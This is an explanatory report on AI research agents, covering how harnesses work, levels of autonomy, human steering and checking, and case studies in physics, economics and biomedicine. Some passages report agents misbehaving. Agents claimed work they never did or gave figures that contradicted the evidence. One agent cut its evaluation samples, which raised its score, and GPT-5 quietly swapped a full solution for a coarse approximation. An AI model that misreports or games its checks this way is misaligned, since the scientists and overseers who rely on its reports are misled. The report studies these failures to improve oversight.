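# Scientists and AI research agents: who steers, who checks, and how far research can be automated

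## What research agents do and how scientists direct them

A research agent is a large language model that plans and takes many steps toward a research goal, using tools. These tools usually let it run code and search the literature, and sometimes operate laboratory equipment. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and then waits, an agent chooses a next step, takes it, reads the result and continues, possibly for days. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as an agent if it, rather than a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of research.

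The companies that build the models use agents heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. However, this figure measures hours, which are a poor guide to progress.

### The stages of a research project

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has split the research workflow of an AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. OpenAI sorts its agents' work the same way: decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate. For science in general, interpretation and checking are worth treating as separate stages. The stages of a project are then choosing a question, designing the study, writing the code or running the experiment, analysing the data, interpreting the result, writing up and checking, though scientists constantly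 return to earlier stages.

Agents can already choose research questions, at least in the sense that they generate candidates and pursue one. *FARS* (2026) describes a fully automated system that started from nine suggested topics and took no further requests from users. Its agents reviewed the literature, filtered possible directions and wrote proposals, each built around one hypothesis. The designers had required every project to concern AI, need no human annotation and fit a fixed computing budget. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had a coding agent formulate the question, and all five runs produced a revised paper with no research input from a person. But a person had written the one- or two-sentence statement of the research area. The wording of that statement apparently still had a good deal of influence on the choice of question, since the topics changed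 a great deal when the wording changed over 13 earlier trial runs.

Agents are further along in designing experiments. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), a feature in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a July test of Biomni, an agent from the start-up Phylo. Researchers wanted to insert a short piece of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used to carry genes into cells. Biomni chose the sequence, planned the fragment assembly and the bacterial cultures, and proposed a way to check whether the insertion had worked, but it did none of the bench work. In the same article, the Cambridge computational biologist Ross King warns that such protocols look complete but are often unreliable, like a soufflé recipe in the hands of a novice cook.

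Agents are best at writing and running code, partly because a computer can often check the result. Physical experiments are harder. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories where robots and AI work around the clock on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. As the title suggests, the main job left to people is fixing problems, which they can sometimes do remotely.

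*Kosmos* (2025) describes a data-analysis agent that takes a dataset and an open-ended objective and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executed 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate, so readers can expect about one statement in five to be inaccurate.

Agents have a mixed record at interpretation, which means deciding what the results are evidence of. Zhang reports that a Stanford geneticist gave Kosmos a dataset of 30 million rows, and the agent ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. A previously unnoticed feature of cancer cells turned up only after the geneticist corrected it. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes agents that did better in an experiment on quantum spins in diamond. Their first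 result agreed with their prediction, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had been drifting. The agents classed the result as inconclusive and changed the protocol without changing the acceptance criteria, which the revised experiment then met. Many human researchers would have stopped at the first result, though this is only one demonstration in one laboratory.

Papers written by agents can be fluent without being true. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and for the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. GPT-6-Astra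 passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it. The grading was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single item, and the grader was GPT-6-Astra, the model that came out best.

Agents can also check one another. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed 936 studies. The agents checked claims reliably when they ran the code behind them. Almost a third of the first laboratory's agents (20 of 62) also announced corrections to their own findings before the studies came out.

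### How an agent works

The model at the centre of a research agent only reads and writes text. Everything else is part of the harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Many authors call the harness a scaffold.

Suppose a biologist asks an agent to estimate growth rates from a spreadsheet. The model writes a short program. The harness runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and websites the code can reach, and adds the output to the model's input. If the output is an error message, the model writes a corrected program. If it is a table of growth rates, the model might plot them next. The loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or the harness stops it.

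A harness can also start subagents, additional copies of a model, each with a narrower job. Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating hypotheses, uses some subagents to propose ideas and others to criticise and rank them (Google DeepMind, *Conjecture Machines*, 2026).

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills during a long project, the harness has to compress or clear it, and anything that wasn't written down is lost. So engineers split the work into pieces and have the agent keep files. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes using this approach for a program that predicts the afterglow of the Big Bang. An instruction file held the goals, including agreement to within 0.1% with an established program called CLASS. A progress file recorded completed work and failed approaches,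 with the reasons they failed, so that the next session wouldn't try them again. CLASS served as a test oracle, a trusted reference the agent could compare its output with at any time. Mishra-Sharma checked in occasionally by phone.

After a few days, the new program agreed with CLASS to within 1% across its main outputs, though its accuracy was not acceptable in every regime. For a while, the agent tested its code with only one set of parameter values, and it spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted instantly.

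Some parts of a harness compensate for a particular model's habits. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would end tasks early as its context window filled, so it added context resets to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this habit, which made the resets useless. Any finding about what "agents" can do is therefore specific to the model and harness tested.

### Steering, feedback and checking

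One imaginary laboratory can illustrate the few terms that need defining. Its scientists want to know whether a compound slows yeast growth, and an agent designs the tests, operates the instruments and analyses the data.

*Steering* means the human decisions that set or change the agent's course, such as a lab head's decision to drop the highest dose because it kills every cell. *Feedback* is information on how the work is going, from a person, a test, another model or an experiment. A reading that shows no growth in the untreated yeast is feedback but not steering. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide human feedback into evaluation ("this plot is unconvincing"), guidance ("try a lower temperature") and correction, where the scientist edits the agent's work directly. In most of the systems they reviewed, people set the goal and judge the finished product. Fewer let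 a scientist comment on the plan or interrupt at any moment.

*Planning decisions* determine what to do and what counts as done, such as how large a slowdown the laboratory will accept as an effect. *Execution decisions* determine how to do it, such as which software to use to fit the growth curves. *Research judgement*, or research taste, is the ability to tell which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has failed. A biologist uses it when distrusting a growth curve that looks too smooth. An *approval point* is a fixed step where the agent must wait for a person's decision, such as before ordering more of the compound. Anthropic's *Claude Science*, a desktop research agent, requires approval for each new folder, network host and remote job, which protects the user's computer and data but does not improve the quality of the science.

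*Verification* checks that the agent did the work correctly, for example by confirming that the code computes the growth rate the paper reports. *Validation* tests whether the claim holds in the world, for example by having a second laboratory grow fresh yeast and look for the same slowdown. Testing is much harder in some fields than in others. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A *silent error* is a mistake that raises no warning and leaves the output looking normal, as when the agent reads micrograms as milligrams and draws a chart that looks fine. *Full automation* means that no person chooses the question, directs the work or checks the result. The laboratory's owner only switches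 the system on, and it goes on to publish a paper about yeast.

### Levels of autonomy

*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide for mathematics and machine learning, distinguishes five levels. A researcher may use several within one project.

| Level | Name | What the AI does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Classical | Nothing | Everything |
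| 1 | Consultant | Answers questions in a chat | Asks and evaluates |
| 2 | Typist | Writes code and text but runs nothing | Thinks, reviews, decides |
| 3 | Collaborator | Implements and runs one described task | Reviews each output, assigns the next task |
| 4 | Research associate | Runs a series of experiments from a plan | Steers and audits |

The step from level 3 to level 4 changes the researcher's daily work most, because the agent no longer waits between experiments. The researcher supplies a question with criteria for success, the tools and data, and any earlier work. The agent asks clarifying questions and drafts a plan. Once the researcher approves it, the agent cycles through implementing, evaluating, analysing and recording, and keeps a running report and a to-do list. The researcher occasionally reads the report and changes the priorities while the work continues.

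In the longest session, the agent worked for more than 20 hours without human intervention to improve Muon, a method for adjusting a language model's weights during training. It documented more than 40 experiments, and its best variant lowered a standard measure of prediction error by about 5% compared with Muon. Zimmer and colleagues treat this result as a starting point because the tests covered only one architecture and one dataset, and they could not guarantee that the idea was new.

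They also give their agents ten rules, each written after a failure they had seen. One agent reduced the number of evaluation samples to save time, which happened to improve its score. Another ran out of memory and concluded that the method "doesn't scale", but the cause was code that could be fixed. Agents also kept stopping to ask whether they should continue.

That last habit seems at odds with a small test by Emami and colleagues, who gave an agent built on GPT-5-mini a tool for asking the user questions. Over ten complete research tasks, the agent asked only one question and otherwise made assumptions where the task was ambiguous. The explanation may be that asking permission to continue is easier than noticing that a crucial piece of information is missing. However, GPT-5-mini is a small model, and ten tasks are few.

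OpenAI's agents fall around levels 3 and 4. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Even so, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, but this measure would understate anyone's planning because a decision takes far fewer words than a program.

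The Berlin scale has no level 5. Zimmer and colleagues believe that mathematical research is not fully automatable and decline to speculate on whether that will change.

### From robot scientists to the agents of 2026

Attempts to automate scientific discovery are much older than language models. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces them back to DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, and then describes BACON, which rediscovered known scientific laws from tables of numbers. Neither ran laboratory experiments, but the robot scientist Adam did. It represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in formal logic, selected experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King, who worked on Adam, calls it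 the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for new drugs and became the model for self-driving laboratories, where each batch of results determines the next batch of experiments. Adam and Eve both worked in narrow domains that their builders had described in detail.

Language models loosened that restriction. The Japanese company Sakana AI presented *The AI Scientist* (2024), which went from an idea through code and analysis to a manuscript and a simulated peer review. *OmniScientist* (2025) recounts that in 2025 a second version produced three papers for a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and that the workshop accepted one. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a Google system built instead for a "scientist-in-the-loop", who sets the goal and judges the hypotheses. In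 its best-known trial, the microbiologist José Penadés gave Co-Scientist a problem about the spread of antibiotic resistance. Within two days it ranked first the explanation that his team had spent most of a decade establishing and had not yet published. *Nature* published work on Co-Scientist and on Robin, an agent from the organisation FutureHouse, in May 2026. By that autumn agents were running whole studies, including Arai's diamond experiment.

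### Three views of the scientist's role

People disagree about what role scientists will have. Some expect people to set the direction while agents carry out the work. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist interviewed by Google DeepMind, expects research to move "from hands-on execution to high-level orchestration". Others think agents just haven't learned to set direction yet, and that the human share of the work will keep shrinking. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028, and King thinks progress towards machines that make Nobel-quality discoveries is ahead of its 2050 schedule. A third view concerns what science is for and who is responsible for it. It holds that people should not hand science over entirely, even if agents become able to do all of it.

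Four questions separate these positions. The first is whether science will follow the same path as programming, where coding assistants quickly took over much of the routine work. The second is whether agents can judge what is worth doing, because if they can, the case for human directors is much weaker. The third is how agents' errors go unnoticed, since directors cannot correct mistakes they do not see. The fourth is whether checking can keep up with what agents produce, both in fields where a computer can test a claim in seconds and in fields where researchers must first grow cells.

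## The case for scientists as directors of agents

Many people who build agents think scientists will direct research while agents carry it out. Latysheva, who expects research to become a matter of orchestration, told Google DeepMind that scientists would start the workday by reviewing what their agents had run overnight and "tweaking their direction". She added that agents aren't fully reliable yet, which is one reason someone has to review their work.

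Whereas Latysheva makes a forecast, Dashun Wang, a professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, makes a recommendation in his *Nature* article *AI Agents are 'Aeroplanes for the Mind'* (2026). He builds on Steve Jobs's description of the computer as a bicycle for the mind and argues that agents are more like aeroplanes, because they speed people up even more but are harder to control, and mistakes can have huge consequences. In Kellogg Insight's *Aeroplanes for the mind* (2026), he adds that a bicycle crash does mostly local damage, while an aeroplane crash can be catastrophic for everyone on board and people on the ground. He therefore wants a researcher to act as "pilot-in-command" of a crew of agents. His main worry is that fast, unreflective science will settle on the same mistakes everywhere. His team has built its own set of agents, SciSciGPT, which analyse data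 and draw charts for research about science itself.

Latysheva's forecast would be wrong if agents learned to direct themselves well. Wang's recommendation might still hold, because Wang wants platforms that preserve "creativity, responsibility and surprise", and responsibility doesn't automatically pass to whoever is most capable.

### The acts that make up steering

The biotechnology magazine GEN reports a division of labour in which an AI runs the experiment and scientists frame the objectives, set the constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results. A fuller list of the scientists' tasks has seven items, and an agent could take over some of them without the others.

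The scientist first *chooses the question*. *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, describes the institute's work with cancer researchers on a system called AutoDiscovery. Some of the system's hypotheses were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense, and it became much more useful once the researchers contributed their expertise.

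The scientist then *fixes conventions and constraints*, such as the units, the permitted data and the computing budget. Without them, an agent has to ask or guess, and the one that Emami and colleagues tested nearly always guessed. The scientist also *freezes definitions* by deciding what will count as a result before seeing any results. People who can see the answer may adjust an analysis until it looks right, often without noticing. An agent can try dozens of variants in an afternoon, which makes this more likely. Finally, the scientist *approves costly or irreversible steps*, such as using a week of supercomputer time.

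*Redirecting* means changing the course of work in progress. Emami and colleagues recount how a physicist used GPT-5 to build a simplified model of a burn spreading through fusion fuel. GPT-5 turned the physicist's concept into equations and code, but the physicist had to tune the starting conditions by hand, recognise when the output was still noise, and object when GPT-5 quietly replaced a full numerical solution with a coarse approximation. Someone without training in physics would probably have accepted the approximation.

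*Stopping* requires judging that the evidence is sufficient or that the approach has failed. This can be difficult to judge. One agent in the Berlin group's guide decided that a method couldn't scale when the real problem was code that could be fixed. Finally, the scientist *interprets* the result and decides which claims to put in the paper.

### A worked example from particle physics

*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) records most of these acts in a single project. The team asked an agent running on OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex to repeat a published study and then extend it.

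In the original study, physicists investigated whether pairs of Z bosons from decaying Higgs bosons would violate a Bell inequality, a classical limit on correlations that quantum mechanics can exceed, at a proposed electron–positron collider called CEPC. The collider doesn't exist yet, so they used Monte Carlo simulation. They generated random collisions according to known physics, passed them through a simulated detector and analysed the output as if it were real data. Each Z boson decays into two muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. The physicists used the muons' angles to calculate a single number, $I_3$, and a value above 2 violates the inequality. The analysis is a demanding test for an agent because a mistake anywhere in the chain of programs can shift $I_3$.

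| Stage | What the agent did | What the human did | Purpose of the human's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial audit | Read the paper and files, worked out the steps, listed ambiguities | Set the goal, the sources, the tool limits and the rules of the comparison | Prevent a premature start, silent assumptions and tuning to the published answer |
| Theory | Put the formulas into code and tested their consistency | Required validation from first principles, rejected ad hoc adjustments | Establish the measure before adding the detector |
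| Production setup | Built and tested the simulation chain | Authorised production runs and major configuration changes | Keep control of the official version |
| Anomaly and mechanism | Proposed controls, tested explanations, rejected unsuitable measures | Approved frozen definitions, judged whether controls made physical sense | Prevent changes after seeing results, keep responsibility for interpretation |
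| Manuscript | Organised results, drafted text, checked consistency | Chose the claims, revised the interpretation, approved the text | Keep the authors responsible for the publication |

The agent's first instructions allowed it only to read the local files and write down what the analysis required, tracing each physics choice to a place in the source where possible. If the source left something unspecified, the agent had to record the ambiguity rather than fill the gap itself. It had to stop before installing software or simulating anything. Later instructions allowed it to implement the theory, then to run small tests and development samples, and only at the end to produce the full sample.

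The researchers also told the agent not to use the published values of $I_3$ as targets. The agent could still have looked them up, so this was a weaker safeguard than a blinded test. But the project rules forbade the most obvious shortcut, rescaling the formula until it gave the known answer.

Before evaluating the full sample of 200,000 simulated collisions, the team froze the definition of $I_3$, the rule for pairing muons, the order of the detector stages, four mass thresholds, the random seeds and the method for estimating uncertainty. They compared the results with the published ones only after that. The agent's analysis gave 2.774, 2.873, 3.033 and 3.090 at the four thresholds, against published values of 2.823, 2.913, 3.092 and 3.048. All four agree to within 2%, but the thresholds select overlapping sets of events, so the four agreements are far from independent.

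An anomaly found during development shows why the freeze mattered. In an early sample of 1,000 collisions, muon isolation, a filter that discards a muon if there is too much other activity close to it, seemed to raise $I_3$ by 0.661. When the team applied the final definitions to the same collisions, the shift fell to 0.235, with a 95% interval from −0.310 to 0.767, so it could easily have been zero. In the full sample it was 0.043, with an uncertainty of 0.019. A less careful team might have based a paper on the first figure, which was about fifteen times too large.

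The extension was more open-ended. The detector changed $I_3$ slightly, and the researchers asked the agent to find out why without suggesting an answer. The agent identified isolation as the largest single cause, then considered whether nearby jets, which are sprays of particles, were making muons fail the filter. Its own check showed that it couldn't rely on the distance to the nearest jet, which was exactly zero for 37.5% of the muons because the list of jets included the muon itself. The agent switched to the distance between each muon and the two quarks that had started the jets. The filter kept only 8.6% of the muons closest to a quark and 97–98% of those far away.

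This part of the study doesn't fit a simple division in which humans direct and machines execute. The agent did some of the planning, since it decided which explanation to test next and when to give one up. The human mostly set rules, granted permissions and judged whether the proposed controls made physical sense. Some of the rules, such as "record ambiguities instead of guessing", would work equally well in another project, so a scientist could reuse them.

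It is hard to tell how much steering the project needed. Gao and colleagues list the major interventions but not every message, and an expert can convey a lot in ordinary chat. They also did not record how long the human spent working, so they make no claim about a speed-up. For future tests, they propose measuring human time and the number and type of interventions.

### An economics system with two approval points

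Other designs involve people much less. *HLER* (Chen Zhu and Xiaolu Wang, 2026) describes a system for empirical economics in which agents inspect a dataset, propose questions, estimate statistical models, write a paper and review it. The two approval points are at the start, when a researcher picks the question, and at the end, when the researcher decides whether the paper is good enough to finalise.

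Zhu and Wang ran the system 14 times on three datasets, including a Chinese health survey with 57,203 observations. Twelve runs went from raw data to a reviewed manuscript with no manual intervention beyond the planned approval points. Fees for the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged between $0.80 and $1.50 per run.

The system's agents examine the data before proposing questions. Of 79 questions proposed this way, 69 (87%) were feasible, compared with 34 of 82 (41%) when the same model was given only the dataset's name and a broad topic. Two researchers judged feasibility by checking whether the variables existed, the design suited the data and the system could run the method. However, the improvement came from giving the model better information, which required no human judgement. A feasible question can still be dull, which is presumably why a person makes the final choice.

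The two approval points leave the middle of the project to the agents, including the choice of statistical model. In the physics study, a human had to approve changes to decisions of this kind once the team had frozen them. Economics seems to need the same protection at least as much, since Zhu and Wang cite evidence that different teams given the same data and question can reach meaningfully different estimates because of their modelling choices. HLER's reviewing agent can also request alternative models after seeing the first results. The researcher receives a finished paper at the end and would have to search the saved outputs to see what else the agents had tried. Two approval points are probably enough for finding out cheaply whether a question deserves a proper study, but they seem too few for a result that might inform policy.

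### What Penadés and Peltz contributed

In the best-known trial of Co-Scientist, the system took two days to reach an explanation that had taken Penadés's team most of a decade, which can look like an argument against human directors. The question was how cf-PICIs, mobile pieces of bacterial DNA that can package themselves in virus-like shells, come to exist in many bacterial species. The top explanation of the five Co-Scientist returned was that cf-PICIs combine with tails from different viruses, which lets them enter new hosts. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to check whether his computer had been compromised.

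The humans contributed the question and the evidence. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes how the researchers had already made the discovery themselves. They therefore knew that the question had an interesting answer, which scientists don't normally know in advance. They could also recognise the right explanation immediately because they had already done the experiments. Another laboratory would have had five plausible candidates and a lot of work left to test them. Producing a hypothesis took two days, while most of the decade went into proving one.

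The liver fibrosis trial is more informative because nobody knew the answer. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) looked for existing drugs that might treat fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Gary Peltz's team at Stanford asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about epigenomic changes, which alter how cells use their genes but not the genes themselves. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein, HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. Peltz reviewed the literature and picked two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

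The researchers tested drugs against all five targets on tiny liver-like structures grown from human stem cells. They had engineered the cells to glow when they produced collagen, the main material of scars, and they added a protein that provokes scarring. The drugs against Peltz's two targets didn't reduce fibrosis. Of the drugs against Co-Scientist's three, the DNMT1 drug didn't work and was toxic to the cells, but the HDAC drug and all three BRD4 drugs blocked fibrosis at non-toxic doses. The HDAC drug, vorinostat, already has US approval as a cancer treatment.

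Peltz and his colleagues chose the disease, narrowed the search to epigenomics, built the test system and ran every experiment. Co-Scientist suggested single-cell RNA sequencing to see how the drugs worked. The only task that humans and Co-Scientist both did was choosing targets, and Co-Scientist did better. But there were just five targets, and if exactly two of them were going to work, chance alone would put both among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

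These cases support a narrower claim than advocates of scientists as directors sometimes make. The scientists were needed to frame the problem and test the answers, but the trials give no reason to think experts are better at picking the most promising candidate.

### The difficulty of redirecting an agent

To direct an agent, a scientist must be able to change its course. Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder, a research scientist at Ai2, argues that current agents are still hard to steer through long investigations. A new paper may change what researchers know, or an experiment may make a neglected finding look important. The scientist then needs to revise the agent's instructions, context or tools without starting again or retraining the model.

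Emami and colleagues sort 19 representative systems by their main channel for human feedback, and only four are designed to let a scientist step in at any moment. Even with such a system, the scientist has to watch continuously unless the agent asks for help when it needs it.

Making agents ask questions more often isn't an easy remedy. When Emami and colleagues required their GPT-5-mini agent to ask a question before every action, it asked 92 over ten tasks, and its average score fell from 0.39 to 0.24. But the only reply it received was an automatic prompt to continue. The experiment therefore shows that interruptions without useful answers do harm, but it didn't test how an expert's answers would have affected the score.

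The physics study suggests that scientists can avoid this problem by redirecting the agent between steps instead of during them. Gao and colleagues divided the work into stages, authorised each one separately and kept exploratory analyses apart from the official files, so a change of plan didn't endanger what they had already validated. But the agent has to wait for approval between stages. A scientist who instead lets it work overnight and reviews the results in the morning, as Latysheva imagines, risks the agent spending the whole night on the wrong thing.

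### Whether "direction" only means what agents can't do yet

A sceptic can object that the directors' view is impossible to refute, because whenever agents master a task, supporters can reclassify it as execution and say that humans still provide direction. This is partly true. Designing an experiment would have counted as direction a few years ago, and agents now do it. They also generate research questions, and in the physics study the agent chose its own hypotheses. Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians are left to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next. Mathematicians would still provide direction, but their role would be much smaller than it is now.

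The best reply separates two reasons for giving a task to a person. The first is that the person does it better. Gao and colleagues had a human enforce the rule against silent assumptions because agents make them, so a more reliable agent would weaken the case for that supervision. The second is that someone has to answer for the result. A human approved the final manuscript so that the authors would remain responsible for it, and that reason would hold even if the agent wrote flawless papers. Supporters who rely only on the first reason should expect the director's job to shrink as agents improve, while those who rely on the second need to explain why responsibility requires involvement in the work and not just a signature.

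The claim that people do it better is at least testable. Emami and colleagues offer a simple model in which the value of a team of humans $H$ and agents $A$ is

$$U(H,A) = CA(H,A) - CD(H,A).$$

Here $CA$ is how much better the team performs than its best member would alone, and $CD$ is what the team loses by working together, including the time people spend reading and explaining. If an agent would score 80 on a project alone and 85 with direction, direction is worthwhile only if $CD$ is equivalent to less than 5 points. If the agent would also score 85 alone, direction adds work without improving the result.

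Emami and colleagues report that research on combining people and AI has rarely found teams that beat their best member. They suspect this is partly because such studies are expensive and researchers have more incentive to work on autonomy. The physics study, HLER and the two Co-Scientist trials all lacked a comparison between a directed agent and the same agent working alone. They show that scientists can get good work out of agents by directing them, but not how much the direction improved the work. Emami and colleagues suggest starting with cheaper measures, such as how heavily a scientist edits the agent's output, and running full comparisons where the early results are strong.

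## The case that the human share will keep shrinking

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, thinks the director's job is already shrinking for its own staff. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argues that "the human role is narrowing at each step" of AI development. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from a reputation for good ones, but most of the essay's reasoning doesn't depend on trusting the company.

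### From set tasks to choosing problems

Favaro and Clark compare Claude's progress to a career at Anthropic. A new employee is given a specific task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced one is given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude is now somewhere around the middle of this progression. In engineering, people still set the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In research, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it is still much worse at choosing goals.

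Favaro and Clark argue that even if Claude never develops good research taste, it speeds up progress by letting each researcher steer far more work than before. To the objection that choosing goals matters most, they reply that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this kind of work.

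This is a stronger argument that research will speed up than that the human share will shrink. Incremental research also involves many choices, since someone has to decide which of a hundred possible fixes deserves an expensive training run. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, which probably makes those choices more important. The argument also fits AI research better than most sciences. An experiment on a language model is a program, so an agent can run the whole loop of trying and fixing, whereas a biologist's loop includes growing cells, which an agent can't speed up.

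Favaro and Clark also suggest that research taste might be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. Models used to be bad at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, and are now good at both. There are early signs of this pattern in research. Newer Claude models are better than older ones at choosing the next step of an investigation, and in one AI safety project agents designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

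But jokes may be a poor guide to research. The internet is full of jokes and explanations of them, and a reader can tell immediately whether an explanation works. It can take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking, so a model has much less to learn from. Favaro and Clark concede that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgement to choose good research questions.

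### Three possible futures

Anthropic describes three ways the next years could go. In one, progress levels off, either because more data and computing power might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chips and electricity might run short. Even then, today's models would keep spreading through the economy, and a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000. Favaro and Clark think progress is unlikely to level off, because no ability they can measure has done so yet.

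In another scenario, agents do most of AI development while people still set research directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more. Favaro and Clark think we are probably heading toward this scenario.

The most extreme future is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Computing power would then determine the pace of progress, and people would mostly oversee and verify the output of a "virtual lab".

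So the future Anthropic considers likely is the one Latysheva expects, but they disagree about how long it would last. Even in the most extreme future, people still check the results, so research would not be fully automated as long as that checking is real.

### What happened to human partners in chess

Chess is a precedent for a human-machine partnership that changed as the machine improved. After losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a person and a program play as a team, called a centaur. The person contributed strategic judgement and the program did the calculation. King concludes from this that human help that was valuable when programs were imperfect "may become neutral or harmful" as the programs get stronger. If a program is much better than its human partner, most of the partner's corrections will be mistakes.

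When people played chess with the help of programs, their role changed before it shrank. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), Kasparov noticed that people moved from strategy to "quality control", making sure the program's moves fitted their broader plan. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, reports that ordinary chess skill predicted results less well once players used strong programs, while skill at selecting, configuring and tuning the programs became more important. A similar change in science would favour people who are good at managing agents over those who are good at experiments.

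Evidence from outside chess supports the same conclusion. Teams of people and AI rarely beat their best member, as Emami and colleagues noted. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that human involvement often lowered performance when the AI was better than the human alone.

Still, chess is an unusually easy case for machines. The rules define winning, and players learn the result within hours. Scientists have to decide what is worth finding out, and their work has no final score. King expects machines to take over some of the work of formulating questions and interpreting results, but he also expects people to take on new roles, choosing objectives and deciding between those that conflict. He thinks the most capable scientific systems will combine people and machines for the foreseeable future.

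### How the remaining human work limits speed

Even a small amount of human work can slow a project down a lot. Suppose a project takes one unit of time when people do everything. People keep a share $h$ of the work, and agents do the rest $s$ times faster. The human part still takes $h$, and the agents' part takes $(1-h)/s$. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

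Under Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers, the share of work people keep limits how much agents can speed up a project. If agents work 50 times faster than people and people keep 5% of the work, the project takes $0.05 + 0.95/50 = 0.069$ of the original time, making it about 14.5 times faster. If people keep 30%, it is only about 3.2 times faster.

| Share of work left to people ($h$) | Speed-up if agents are 10 times faster | Speed-up if agents are 50 times faster | Limit with infinitely fast agents ($1/h$) |
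|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

The formula suggests that competition could shrink the human share largely regardless of whether agents have good judgement. At $h = 30\%$, replacing agents that are 50 times faster with ones that are 100 times faster raises the overall speedup only from 3.2 to 3.3. Keeping the slower agents and cutting the human share to 15% raises it to 6. A laboratory in a race will therefore be tempted to remove people, even if this makes the work somewhat worse.

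The human share, $h$, includes the time people spend checking as well as the time they spend on direction. Suppose a scientist needs 5% of the original time to choose the question and steer, plus another 25% to check the code and the results. Then $h$ is 30%, and the speed-up is 3.2 instead of the 14.5 it would be without checking. Some of this checking is new work, because people who write an analysis themselves already understand much of it by the time they finish. If the whole 25% is extra, the speed-up drops slightly, to 3.1.

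At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code, and a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. If agents take over checking to save time, people will lose the part of the job that lets them notice when agents go wrong.

The formula simplifies by treating people and agents as taking turns on one project, but a scientist can steer several projects at once and keep busy while the agents run. That scientist would finish more projects, but still no more than $1/h$ times as many as before.

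### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It draws on internal data that outsiders rarely see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the work, holding about fifteen interviews and studying data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. However, Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

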